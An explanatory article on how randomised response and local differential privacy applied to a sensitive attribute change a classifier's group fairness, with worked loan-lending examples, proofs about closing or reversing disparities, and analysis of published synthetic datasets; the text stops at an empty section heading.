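# How training a classifier on privacy-obfuscated data changes its group fairness

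## The question, the measures and the standard comparison

To protect privacy, organisations often obfuscate personal records before using them to train a classifier, a program that learns from past cases to predict a yes-or-no outcome in new ones. They flip some answers at random, add noise to numbers, merge narrow categories into broad ones, or replace the real records with synthetic ones, so that someone who gets hold of the training data should learn little for certain about any one person in it. A classifier trained on obfuscated records learns somewhat different rules, and the change may affect women and men, or black and white applicants, unequally. Researchers on group fairness study such inequalities and disagree about whether obfuscation reduces or increases them.

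Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has the income, occupation, postcode and repayment record of past customers, and it also asks them for their sex. To protect their privacy, an app on each customer's phone changes the answer with a publicly known probability before sending it, so the lender never sees the true answers. The lender trains its classifier on the noisy answers, then applies it to new applicants, whose identity documents state their sex correctly. Would women fare better or worse than if the lender had trained on the true answers?

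### Randomised response and local differential privacy

The app uses a method that *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage, 2016) traces to randomised response, a survey technique that Warner proposed in 1965. The interviewee flips a biased coin out of the interviewer's sight and, depending on the result, answers either the question or its negation, without revealing which.

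Local differential privacy is the modern guarantee that such a method provides. A reporting procedure satisfies it with privacy budget ε if, for every pair of true values a and a′ and every possible report z,

$$\Pr[\text{report } z \mid \text{true value } a] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{report } z \mid \text{true value } a'].$$

Local differential privacy requires any report to be at most e^ε times as likely under one true value as under another, so a small ε means that a report reveals little. It is called "local" because each person's device randomises the record before anyone collects it, whereas in the other main version of differential privacy a trusted curator holds the true records and adds noise afterwards. Google has used the local version to gather statistics from its Chrome browser, and Apple has used it to learn which emoji people type. The ε values of separate reports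 add up, so a customer who reports sex and marital status separately, each with ε = 0.5, has a total ε of 1.

For a yes-or-no value, randomised response meets the limit exactly if the ratio of true reports to false ones is e^ε. That fixes the probability p of a true report:

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

This gives p = 0.62 at ε = 0.5, 0.73 at ε = 1 and 0.95 at ε = 3. If a lender thought a customer equally likely to be a man or a woman, and then received the report "woman", it should put the chance that the customer is a woman at p. Protection is therefore strong at ε = 0.5 and rather weak at ε = 3.

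With k possible values, the procedure keeps the true one with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+k-1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the remaining k − 1 at random, each with probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). More categories mean more lying for the same budget. With five categories and ε = 1, a person reports the truth only 40% of the time.

Randomised response hides individuals' true answers but leaves totals recoverable. If 40% of the customers are women and ε = 1, about 45% of the reports will be "woman", and the lender, knowing p, can work back to 40%. But the noise weakens the link between the noisy column and the rest of the record. Suppose half the customers are women, and 50% of the women and 60% of the men repay. At ε = 1, 73% of the customers who report "woman" are women and 27% are men, so about 53% of them repay, against 57% of those who report "man". The noise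 shrinks the gap from ten percentage points to under five. A classifier trained on the noisy column without correction learns from the smaller gap. In noise-corrected training, the lender instead uses the known p to estimate the original distribution and trains on that estimate. The two choices can lead to quite different classifiers.

At ε = 0 the report is a fair coin toss, and keeping the column is no better than deleting it. It might seem that a classifier without the column could not treat the sexes differently. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this idea "fairness through unawareness" and reject it, because other features can encode the missing one. In the lender's data, occupation probably says a good deal about sex, and a postcode may say a good deal about race. A feature of this kind, statistically dependent on the sensitive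 attribute (the group membership by which one judges fairness), is a proxy for it. Proxies weaken the privacy as well as the fairness. Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, point out that a collector can exploit such correlations to infer the very value a person has randomised, which is why they randomise several attributes at once. (They call the fairness attribute "protected" and keep "sensitive" for anything private, a difference in wording that can trip up a reader moving between papers.)

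### Three measures of group fairness

A is the sensitive attribute, with A = 1 for the favoured group and A = 0 for the other. Y is the true outcome, where Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Ŷ is the prediction, where Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves the loan. The invented counts below, for 100 men and 100 women, are enough to calculate all three measures.

| | Men (A = 1) | Women (A = 0) |
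|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 50 |
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 35 |
| Would default | 40 | 50 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 5 |
| All approved | 58 | 40 |

Statistical disparity compares approval rates and ignores the true outcome:

$$\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid A=1]-\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid A=0] = 0.58-0.40 = 0.18.$$

When it is zero, the classifier satisfies demographic parity.

The equal opportunity gap looks only at people who would repay, and compares the shares of them who get a loan (the true positive rates):

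$$\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=1]-\Pr[\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=0] = \tfrac{48}{60}-\tfrac{35}{50} = 0.10.$$

The equalised odds gap also takes in the false positive rate, the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan. In the form that Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, give it, it is the larger of the two differences in size:

$$\max\{\,|\mathrm{TPR}_1-\mathrm{TPR}_0|,\ |\mathrm{FPR}_1-\mathrm{FPR}_0|\,\} = \max\{0.10,\ 0.25-0.10\} = 0.15.$$

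These measures can give different results for the same classifier. A perfect classifier would approve the 60 men and 50 women who repay. Its equal opportunity and equalised odds gaps would be zero, but its statistical disparity would be 0.10. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the two outcome-based criteria, count this as a flaw in demographic parity. They also object that a lender can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Their own criteria, however, depend on a trustworthy Y. Makhlouf and Arcolezi (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, note that what a dataset records as the true outcome is sometimes only a past decision, which may have been unfair.

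Several well-known studies instead compare accuracy by group, which can lead to the opposite conclusion. In the table, the classifier judges 78 of the men correctly (48 approved repayers and 30 refused defaulters) and 80 of the women. Women therefore do slightly better on accuracy, although they get far fewer loans.

The sign of a gap matters as much as its size. Obfuscation can shrink a gap, remove it or reverse it, and the reversed gap may be larger than the original. Makhlouf and Arcolezi built two artificial datasets, both with proxies, in which the classifier trained on the original data favoured the group A = 1 by a statistical disparity of 0.39. After they added enough noise to the sensitive attribute, the disparity became −0.33 in the first dataset and −0.46 in the second. Someone who recorded only absolute values would read the first result as a modest improvement, from 0.39 to 0.33,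 although the difference between the two approval rates had changed by 0.72. They would read the second as a larger disadvantage for the group A = 0, which now had the higher approval rate.

Many papers report absolute values. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh do so for all three measures and, where there are more than two groups, take the largest difference between any pair. This is reasonable for ranking methods by a single number, but it hides any reversal in the sign of the gap. The equalised odds gap has no sign by definition, so identifying which group gained also requires the two underlying differences.

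### Two models and one clean test

To isolate the effect of obfuscation, researchers train the same algorithm twice. Makhlouf and Arcolezi describe the procedure most explicitly, for the case where only the sensitive attribute receives noise. They split the original records at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. They then copy the training part and apply randomised response to column A of the copy, leaving the other features and the outcome unchanged. They train the baseline model on the original training part and the obfuscated-data model on the copy, using the same algorithm (a random forest, which combines many decision trees) and the same settings. Both models then make predictions for the same unaltered test records. The difference between their fairness measures is the effect of the obfuscation. Because the split, the noise and the training all involve chance, they average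 the results over 100 runs.

*On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2023) used the same two-model design with several attributes randomised at once.

Researchers give different reasons for testing on unaltered data, even though obfuscation was meant to keep that data from the lender. Makhlouf and Arcolezi argue that a model will probably receive true values once it is in use, however it was trained. A loan applicant, for example, arrives with an identity document. They add that proxies may reveal the true value anyway. Arcolezi and colleagues instead aim to protect the people in the training set against attacks that reconstruct records or detect whose data was used in training, and the test records are outside that aim.

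In a clean test, the true value of A is both an input to the model and the label the researcher uses to sort people into groups for comparison. If the researcher sorted them by their noisy reports instead, each group would contain some members of the other, and the measured disparity would shrink even though no applicant's decision would change. Results from obfuscated and clean test data are therefore not comparable, even if both papers call the quantity statistical disparity.

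Using the same settings for both models is convenient, but it may favour the baseline, since settings that suit clean data need not suit noisy data. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) examined this for a method that adds noise during training. Tuning the private model separately did not reliably remove the extra disparity, though it could give a better balance of accuracy and fairness than reusing the baseline's settings. It also reduced privacy, because each round of tuning leaks a little more about the data. The two-model comparison therefore measures the effect of noise when the settings are fixed, which may differ slightly from its effect when a careful practitioner retunes the model.

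### Where the noise goes, and why the titles disagree

Noise can enter the lender's table in three places. Noise in the sensitive attribute blurs the difference between the sexes that the classifier learns, while income and repayment stay exact. Noise in the other features, such as income, makes repayers harder to tell from defaulters, perhaps more so in one group than in the other. Noise in the label means that the classifier learns from some customers marked as defaulters who in fact repaid. There is no reason to expect all three to have the same effect on fairness, and papers on privacy and fairness often differ in where the noise is added.

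The titles of papers on this question can confuse a newcomer because they seem to contradict each other. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) reported that accuracy falls most for under-represented groups. *(Local) Differential Privacy Has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness* (Arcolezi et al., 2023) and *Randomized Response Has No Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Carey, Bhaila and Wu, 2023) seem to say the opposite. The question is still unsettled, and *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) has the subtitle "How DP-SGD Harms Fairness and Robustness".

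Much of the conflict between the two papers comes from their different methods and measures, so both could be entirely right. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added noise during training, not to the data, using DP-SGD, the technique in the 2026 subtitle. DP-SGD limits the influence of each training example and adds noise to the model's updates. They measured only accuracy by group and left other kinds of unfairness to future work. Arcolezi and colleagues randomised several personal attributes in the training records, including the fairness attribute. They measured approval rates and equal opportunity as well as accuracy by group, and found that fairness improved slightly.

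Carey and colleagues used measures closer to those of the 2019 paper, but their method differed more from it. They randomised the labels, the features or both, then corrected for the noise. For tables they estimated the original distribution from the known probabilities, and for images they adjusted the training objective. They tested fairness by checking whether the two groups' accuracy changed by a similar amount. They say it does not matter for this test whether the groups were equally well served to begin with. A lender whose baseline approved 58% of men and 40% of women could keep that entire gap and still pass.

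The effect of a single training method on group fairness can depend on the measure used. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting who earns over $50,000, Demelius and colleagues found that noisy training widened the gap between women and men in accuracy but not in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

I don't think method explains all of the disagreement, since the data matter too. In *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to the features and compared how well the best possible classifier could separate the two outcomes in each group. Where they added the noise and how they measured fairness stayed the same, but the noise could widen the difference between the groups, leave it roughly unchanged, or narrow it, depending only on how the original features were distributed.

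## Theory: a randomised sensitive attribute that the other features do not reveal

The easiest case to analyse is one in which customers randomise only their sex and nothing else in their records reveals it. Men and women then have the same distribution of incomes, occupations and postcodes, so the features X are statistically independent of the sensitive attribute A. Real data are rarely like this, as Makhlouf, Stefanović, Arcolezi and Palamidessi (2024) acknowledge in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, but the case shows how the noise affects a classifier when no other feature is a proxy for sex.

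### A classifier that follows the majority

Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues sort the training records into cells. The cell (x, a) holds everyone with feature values x and sensitive attribute value a, for example all the women with a particular income, occupation and postcode. Their idealised classifier approves an applicant if at least half of the records in the applicant's cell are positive (the customer repaid) and refuses otherwise.

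The analysis rests on one quantity per cell, the frequency of positive records minus the frequency of negative ones:

$$\Delta(x,a)=\hat{\Pr}[Y=1, X=x, A=a]-\hat{\Pr}[Y=0, X=x, A=a].$$

A cell's margin, Δ, is the share of all training records that are repayers in that cell minus the share that are defaulters in it. If these shares are 9% and 4%, the margin is +0.05. The classifier approves a cell when its margin is zero or more. Because the shares are of the whole data set, a large cell with a modest majority of repayers can have a bigger margin than a small cell in which everyone repaid. Reversing the decision for a cell lowers accuracy by exactly |Δ|.

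Now each customer reports the true sex with probability p and the opposite one otherwise, whatever the rest of the record contains. With plenty of data, the noisy cell for women with features x holds a share p of the real women with those features and a share 1 − p of the men. The same shares apply to repayers and to defaulters, so subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Delta'(x,a)=p\,\Delta(x,a)+(1-p)\,\Delta(x,\bar a),$$

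where ā is the other group. Because p/(1 − p) = e^ε, a group's own margin counts e^ε times as much in its noisy cell as the other group's does. That is 20 times as much at ε = 3, but only 2.7 times at ε = 1 and 1.6 times at ε = 0.5.

### Why the gap can close but not reverse

The conditional disparity at x is the prediction for a man with features x minus the prediction for a woman with the same features, so it can only be 1, 0 or −1. Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues show that noise on A either leaves this disparity unchanged or sets it to zero. They prove this case by case, but subtraction gives a shorter proof.

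If the classifier makes the same prediction for the man and the woman, their margins are both non-negative or both negative. Any weighted average of the two margins is on the same side of zero, so the noise changes neither prediction and creates no gap.

If the baseline model approves the man and refuses the woman, the men's margin is the larger one. The mixing formula gives

$$\Delta'(x,1)-\Delta'(x,0)=(2p-1)\,[\Delta(x,1)-\Delta(x,0)],$$

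which is positive whenever p is above one half. The men's noisy margin is therefore still the larger. To reverse the gap, the noisy model would have to refuse the man on a negative margin and approve the woman on a non-negative one, which is impossible. It can keep the gap, approve both or refuse both. The same argument works with the sexes swapped.

The result carries over to statistical disparity because X and A are independent. The same share of men and of women has features x, so

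$$\text{statistical disparity}=\sum_x \Pr[X=x]\,\big(\hat Y(x,1)-\hat Y(x,0)\big),$$

a weighted average of the conditional disparities. If these all point the same way, closing some of them moves the average towards zero and cannot push it past zero.

The condition in that sentence is an assumption that Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues call uniform discrimination. Under it, if the repayment rate favours one group at some x, it never favours the other group at a different x. They consider this natural, arguing that a parole system that is harsher on one ethnic group for minor crimes is unlikely to be easier on it for serious ones. But the theorem fails without this assumption. Suppose there are two equally common profiles and equal numbers of men and women. At the first profile the men's margin is +0.10 and the women's is −0.025. At the second, the men's is −0.10 and the women's is +0.10.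 The baseline model approves half of each sex, so the disparity is zero. With noise at ε = 1, the model approves everyone at the first profile but still only the women at the second. It therefore approves all the women and half the men, and the disparity is −0.5. At least one of the real data sets in their paper, on German credit applicants, violates the assumption.

The mixing formula also shows how much noise it takes to close a gap. The man keeps his approval if e^ε times his group's margin outweighs the women's, and the woman keeps her refusal if e^ε times her group's margin outweighs the men's. The gap survives only if both hold. Apart from exact ties, that means

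$$e^{\varepsilon}>\max\left\{\left|\frac{\Delta(x,1)}{\Delta(x,0)}\right|,\ \left|\frac{\Delta(x,0)}{\Delta(x,1)}\right|\right\}.$$

The two ratios are inverses of each other, so only the one above 1 matters. The threshold for ε is the logarithm of the ratio of the larger margin to the smaller.

### A worked example

The paper's first synthetic data set, S1, has a single yes-or-no feature. Scaled to 100 of the lender's customers, it looks like this.

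| | Men (A = 1) | Women (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 35, all repaid | 15, all defaulted |
| x = 1 | 35, all repaid | 15, all repaid |

Half of the men and half of the women have x = 0, so x reveals nothing about sex. The baseline model approves every man but only the women with x = 1, so its statistical disparity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It makes no mistakes, so its equal opportunity gap is zero.

At x = 1 both margins are positive, so noise changes nothing. At x = 0 the margins are +0.35 for men and −0.15 for women, so the gap closes once ε falls below ln(0.35/0.15) = 0.85. (The paper inverts this ratio, which would give −0.85, but its stated value is correct.) The table shows the expected contents of the noisy cell for women with x = 0. The repayers in that cell are all men whose phones reported "woman".

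| ε | Repayers in the cell | Defaulters in the cell | Decision | Statistical disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 14.3 | refuse | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 11.0 | refuse | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 9.3 | approve | 0 |
| 0.1 | 16.6 | 7.9 | approve | 0 |

Below the threshold, the lender approves everyone. It reaches demographic parity by lending to 15 women who will all default, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 85%. The equal opportunity gap stays at zero.

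Adding noise makes the data more equal well before it makes the classifier more equal. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that randomised response never widens the largest difference between groups in the rate of positive labels. In S1 the true repayment rates are 100% for men and 50% for women. At ε = 1 the rates are 93% among reported men and 73% among reported women, so the gap falls from 0.50 to 0.20. The classifier's disparity is still 0.50 at ε = 1, because the noise has not changed the majority in any cell.

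Ghoukasian and Asoodeh have a theorem that connects the two gaps, but only under strong conditions. The two classifiers must be equally accurate, and each must approve exactly as many people as have positive labels. No other classifier can improve on either one's accuracy or disparity without doing worse on the other measure. Each group must also make up the same share of both data sets, and randomised response changes those shares unless the groups are equal in size. In S1 at ε = 1, 59% of customers report "man" although 70% are men, so the theorem does not apply.

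### A step in theory, a slope in experiments

The model predicts that the disparity in S1 stays at 0.5 down to the threshold and then drops straight to zero. When Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues trained random forests on S1, the disparity began to fall at ε = 0.85 and kept falling until the groups reached parity.

Much of the difference comes from averaging over runs. The formula gives the expected contents of a noisy cell, but the actual contents vary from run to run. Suppose the lender has 1,000 training records in the proportions of S1. At ε = 1 the noisy cell for women with x = 0 is expected to hold about 94 repayers and 110 defaulters, but chance moves the difference by about 10 in a typical run, and repayers outnumber defaulters in roughly one run in fifteen. Those runs have a disparity of about zero and the rest about 0.5, so the average is about 0.47. It is about 0.25 at the threshold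 and about 0.03 at ε = 0.7. The average therefore changes gradually with ε even though each run's disparity is close to either zero or 0.5. With 100,000 records this change would happen over a range of ε ten times narrower, and with unlimited data the average would jump at the threshold.

The choice of ε values probably adds to the effect. For the synthetic data, the paper tests ε = 0.85 and 0.5 but nothing in between, so even a sharp drop would look gradual in a line plot.

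Even without any randomness, the statistical disparity can fall almost smoothly if the data contain many feature profiles. Each profile x has its own threshold, and closing the gap there lowers the disparity by the share of people with that profile. The disparity therefore falls in at most two steps with two profiles, but in many small steps with hundreds.

### Which group's treatment changes

When the noise closes a gap, it changes only one group's prediction. Below the threshold, the larger margin outweighs the smaller one even in the smaller one's noisy cell, so both groups get the decision that matches the sign of the larger margin. In S1 the men had the larger margin and it was positive, so the women with x = 0 gained loans.

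Now exchange the sizes of the groups, so that there are 30 men and 70 women who behave exactly as before. At x = 0 the margins are +0.15 for men and −0.35 for women. The baseline disparity is again 0.5 and the threshold is again 0.85, but below it the lender refuses everyone with x = 0. The statistical disparity is zero, as before. This time no woman has gained anything, and 15 men who would have repaid have lost their loans. The equal opportunity gap, which was zero, is now −0.5, because the lender approves every woman who would repay and only half of the men. (The paper has a separate theorem for equal opportunity, which relies on a further assumption that both versions of this data set break.)

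Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues stress that their theorems hold whether the disadvantaged group is the minority or the majority. That is correct as far as the direction of the gap goes, since nothing in the proof mentions group size. But size is one of the three factors in a margin:

$$|\Delta(x,a)|=\Pr[A=a]\cdot\Pr[X=x\mid A=a]\cdot|\Gamma(x,a)|,$$

where Γ(x, a) is the share of positive records within the cell minus the share of negative ones. When X and A are independent, the middle factor is the same for both groups and cancels out of the ratio. What remains is the size of each group and how one-sided its record is. A large group usually prevails, but not always. If men are 80% of customers and 55% of them repay at x, while only 10% of the women do, the men's margin is proportional to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the women's to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With enough noise, the lender refuses both.

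The amount of noise needed to close the gap also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If S1 has equal numbers of men and women, the margins at x = 0 become +0.25 and −0.25. The threshold is then zero, so no positive ε closes the gap. With 90 men and 10 women, the threshold rises to ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The same app, set to ε = 1, would leave the disparity of 0.5 unchanged in the first population and remove it in the second.

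This bears on the paper's broader conclusion that the disadvantaged group generally benefits from privacy. In the four synthetic data sets for which Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues plot the two groups separately, the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate tends to rise. In all four, the favoured group has the larger margin at every x where the decisions differ, so equality could only come from approving more people. On Compas, a data set of criminal defendants, they found instead that the rate of favourable predictions stayed the same for black defendants and fell for the rest. Statistical disparity can reach zero either way, but critics of group fairness measures call the second pattern levelling down and object that it makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

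The earlier experiments by Makhlouf and colleagues led to a rule of thumb for predicting which will happen. When they moved the income cut-off that separates positive from negative outcomes, noise mainly raised the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate if positive outcomes were common, and mainly lowered the favoured group's if negative outcomes were common. A possible explanation from the majority-vote model is that positive margins tend to be larger when there are more positive records. The overall balance of outcomes is only a guide, because the effect depends on the two margins at those x where the groups get different decisions, and these could well favour refusal in a data set where most people repay.

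### Almost no budget is the same as no column

At ε = 0, p is one half, so the mixing formula gives both groups the same noisy margin, ½[Δ(x,1) + Δ(x,0)]. Its sign gives the majority outcome among all men and women with features x, so the classifier makes the same predictions as one trained without the sex column.

In S1, every ε below 0.85 produces the same classifier as deleting the column, so a lender that lowers ε from 0.8 to 0.1 gives its customers much more privacy with no further change in accuracy or fairness. In *On the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (2023), Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues state the general result for independent features, which is that the statistical disparity is zero if ε is small enough at every x. The exception is a pair of opposite margins of exactly equal size, as in S1 with equal numbers of men and women. In their 2024 paper, they add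 that removing the attribute eliminates the disparity only because there are no proxies.

### Where the assumptions matter

The majority rule describes a flexible classifier reasonably well when there are a few coarse features and many records. With dozens of features, most cells hold one person or nobody, so any useful classifier has to use data from similar cells. Basic logistic regression, which adds up one weight per feature, cannot choose each cell's decision separately. In both cases the thresholds are at best approximate.

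The model also assumes that the lender takes the noisy reports at face value. A lender that knows p can solve the two mixing equations for the original margins:

$$\Delta(x,a)=\frac{p\,\Delta'(x,a)-(1-p)\,\Delta'(x,\bar a)}{2p-1}.$$

In S1 at ε = 0.5, the noisy margins at x = 0 are +0.16 for men and +0.04 for women, and the formula turns them back into +0.35 and −0.15. The corrected classifier refuses the women with x = 0, as the baseline did, so the disparity returns to 0.5. So with unlimited data, the whole fairness gain in this section depends on training without correction. With limited data the correction is less reliable, because dividing by 2p − 1 magnifies sampling errors about fourfold at ε = 0.5.

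Finally, the theorems cover one attribute with two values. With three groups, noise can open a gap between two groups that the baseline model treated alike. Suppose that at some x three ethnic groups have margins of +0.10, +0.02 and −0.30, so the baseline approves the first two. At ε = 1.1 each person reports the truth 60% of the time and each of the other two answers 20% of the time. The noisy margins are then about +0.004, −0.028 and −0.156, and the classifier approves only the first group. Members of the second group are now refused loans because the noise mixes their small positive margin with the third group's large negative one. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's result on label rates holds for any number of groups, but it limits only the largest difference between any two of them, so it does not rule this out.

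## Theory: a randomised sensitive attribute that the other features partly reveal

When the features X depend on the sensitive attribute A (here, sex), adding noise to A still cannot reverse the gap between a man and a woman with the same features. The proof applies to each profile separately, so the number of men or women with that profile doesn't matter. Overall approval rates, however, depend on how common each profile is among men and women. If 40% of men and 88% of women have a profile, approving only the people who have it gives women a much higher approval rate than men.

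### Unequal treatment and unequal composition

Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove a theorem about the direction in which noise moves the statistical disparity in this case. They do not derive how far it moves, but the distance can be derived from their model. The split below is not in their paper and takes one line of algebra.

Write P(x | 1) for the share of men with features x and P(x | 0) for the share of women. To the statistical disparity, add and subtract the approval rate that women would have if the lender judged them by the rules it applies to men:

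$$\text{statistical disparity}=\underbrace{\sum_x\big(\hat Y(x,1)-\hat Y(x,0)\big)P(x\mid 0)}_{\text{conditional part}}+\underbrace{\sum_x \hat Y(x,1)\big[P(x\mid 1)-P(x\mid 0)\big]}_{\text{composition effect}}.$$

The conditional part is the share of women whom the lender refuses but would approve if they were men with the same features, minus the share for whom the opposite holds. The composition effect is men's approval rate minus women's when the men's rules apply to both. It is positive if men more often have profiles that qualify under those rules, and zero if X and A are independent.

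The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa used this kind of split in 1955 to divide the difference between two groups' rates, such as their death rates, into a part that comes from different rates at each age and a part that comes from different age distributions (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025). Economists use a regression version, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two methods give exactly the same result when the outcome is yes or no and the features are categories, as is the case here.

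### What heavy noise leaves behind

Suppose that wherever the lender's decisions for men and women differ, it approves the man and refuses the woman, and the men's margin there (repayers minus defaulters, as a share of all records) is larger than the women's. Enough noise then turns each of those refusals into an approval. The lender's decisions about men don't change, and neither does the composition effect. The conditional part of the disparity falls to zero, so the new disparity equals the composition effect.

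The result then depends on the composition effect in the original data. If it is positive, the disparity falls but some of it remains. If it is negative, the disparity reverses, and the reversed gap is larger than the original whenever the composition effect is more than half the size of the conditional part. Four of the paper's synthetic data sets, all with features that depend on A, show most of these possibilities. The values here follow from the published frequencies.

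| Data set | Conditional part | Composition effect | Disparity before | Disparity after heavy noise | Gap closes below ε = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.24 |
| S4 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | no gap to close |
| S3 | 0.74 | −0.34 | 0.40 | −0.34 | 1.54 |
| S5 | 0.88 | −0.48 | 0.40 | −0.48 | 0.34 |

In S2 the features partly reveal sex, but every man repaid, so the men's rules approve every profile and differences between men's and women's profiles have no effect. Noise removes the disparity completely, as it would if the features were independent of sex.

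S4 is the opposite case. The lender refuses everyone with x = 0 and approves everyone with x = 1, whatever their sex, and 94% of the men but only 68% of the women have x = 1. Makhlouf and Arcolezi measured a disparity of 0.26 at every noise level down to ε = 0.1. Noise in the sex column cannot change this disparity because the classifier does not use that column. The paper presents the data set as a case of Yule's paradox, in which a model is fair within every subgroup and unfair overall. More unusually, women repay more often than men at both profiles (19% against none at x = 0, and 100% against 85% at x = 1), but less often overall (74% against 80%).

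The table leaves out the case where women already get more loans than men although the lender treats them worse at equal profiles. Suppose 20% of men have a middle income and 20% a high one, while 30% of women have a middle income and 60% a high one. The lender approves everyone with a high income, only the men with a middle income, and nobody with a low one. It approves 40% of men and 60% of women, a disparity of −0.20. If noise leads it to approve the middle-income women too, the disparity becomes −0.50. Makhlouf and Arcolezi identify this as a form of Simpson's paradox and observe that the disparity stays negative after the noise. Their theorem also implies that it cannot move closer to zero. They define the privileged group as the one with more favourable predictions, so here the privileged group, women, gains from the noise, contrary to the general pattern they describe.

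### Data set S5 in full

S5 is the data set in which the gap both reverses and grows. Here it is scaled to 100 of the lender's customers, with x read as income for illustration.

| | Men (A = 1) | Women (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Low income (x = 0) | 3 repaid, 24 defaulted | 0 repaid, 3 defaulted |
| Middle income (x = 1) | 17 repaid, 3 defaulted | 17 repaid, 27 defaulted |
| High income (x = 2) | 3 repaid, 0 defaulted | 3 repaid, 0 defaulted |

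The baseline model refuses everyone with a low income and approves everyone with a high one. Among middle-income applicants, it approves the men, most of whom repaid, and refuses the women, most of whom did not. It approves 23 of the 50 men and 3 of the 50 women, so the gap in approval rates is 0.46 − 0.06 = 0.40. If the model applied the men's rules to the women, 47 of the 50 women would get loans, so the conditional part of the gap is 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88 and the composition effect is 0.46 − 0.94 = −0.48.

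Only the middle-income margins have opposite signs, +0.14 for men and −0.10 for women. By the mixing formula, the gap closes once ε falls below ln(0.14/0.10) = 0.34. Both sexes have 17 middle-income repayers, so replacing some women with men leaves the expected number of repayers in the noisy women's cell at 17. The expected number of defaulters falls, because the men who enter the cell seldom defaulted. It is about 20.5 at ε = 1 and 16.8 at ε = 0.3, where repayers are in the majority and the lender approves.

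Below the threshold the lender approves 23 men and 47 women, and the disparity is 0.46 − 0.94 = −0.48. The paper's measured values, 0.39 and −0.46, are close to the calculated ones. If the middle-income women were refused by chance in two or three of every hundred runs, that would be enough to explain the difference between −0.46 and −0.48. The published frequencies are also rounded.

After the reversal, the lender approves the same 23 men as before and 44 more women, 17 of whom will repay and 27 of whom will default. Its total goes from 26 loans with 3 defaults to 70 loans with 30 defaults, and its accuracy drops from 77% to 67%. Makhlouf and Arcolezi describe the result as discrimination against men. That is correct by approval rates, since men repay slightly more often than women (46% against 40%) and now get half as many loans. But the new classifier is fairer than the old one in how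 it treats two people with the same income.

The same split works for the other group measures, with repayers' features used for the true positive rate and defaulters' features for the false positive rate.

| Measure in S5 | Conditional part | Composition effect | Before | After heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical disparity | 0.88 | −0.48 | 0.40 | −0.48 |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.85 | −0.13 | 0.72 | −0.13 |
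| False positive gap | 0.90 | −0.79 | 0.11 | −0.79 |

The equalised odds gap, the larger of the last two gaps in absolute value, rises from 0.72 to 0.79. The same noise on the same data reduces the equal opportunity gap by more than four fifths but increases the statistical disparity by a fifth and the equalised odds gap by a tenth. An author who reported only equal opportunity would conclude that privacy had greatly improved fairness.

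The men in S3 are the same as in S5, but fewer women have a middle income and more have a low one. The disparity in S3 reverses and shrinks, with the equalised odds gap falling from 0.72 to 0.56. S3 is in one way more worrying, because its threshold is 1.54, compared with 0.34 in S5. A lender that chose ε = 1 would therefore reverse the disparity in S3 but leave the one in S5 unchanged.

### How far the features reveal sex

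The composition effect has a limit that depends on how different the two sexes' features are. Once noise has closed every gap, the lender has one decision Ŷ(x) for each profile, and

$$|\text{statistical disparity}|=\Big|\sum_x \hat Y(x)\big[P(x\mid1)-P(x\mid0)\big]\Big|\;\le\;\tfrac12\sum_x\big|P(x\mid1)-P(x\mid0)\big|.$$

The right-hand side, known as the total variation distance, is zero if men and women have the same distribution of features and one if they have no profile in common. It also measures how well someone could guess a customer's sex from the other columns. With equal numbers of men and women, the best guess is correct with probability (1 + distance)/2.

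In S5 the distance is 0.48, so the best guess is right 74% of the time, and the disparity after noise reaches the limit. In S3 the distance is 0.34, the best guess is right 67% of the time, and the disparity again reaches the limit. In S4 the distance and the disparity are both 0.26. The disparity can be smaller than the limit, as in S2, where the distance is 0.22 but the disparity after noise is zero because the lender approves everyone.

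The limit explains why the measures in S5 behave so differently. Equal opportunity counts only the repayers, and the men and women who repaid have similar incomes, with a distance of 0.13 between them. For false positives the distance is 0.79, because the men who defaulted mostly have low incomes and the women who defaulted mostly have middle ones. A lender can calculate these distances from a small sample of records that include true sex before it decides on any noise. The calculation is reassuring only if the distances are small. With dozens of features, men and women may overlap so little that the limit is close to one and does not rule anything out.

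### Whose decisions change

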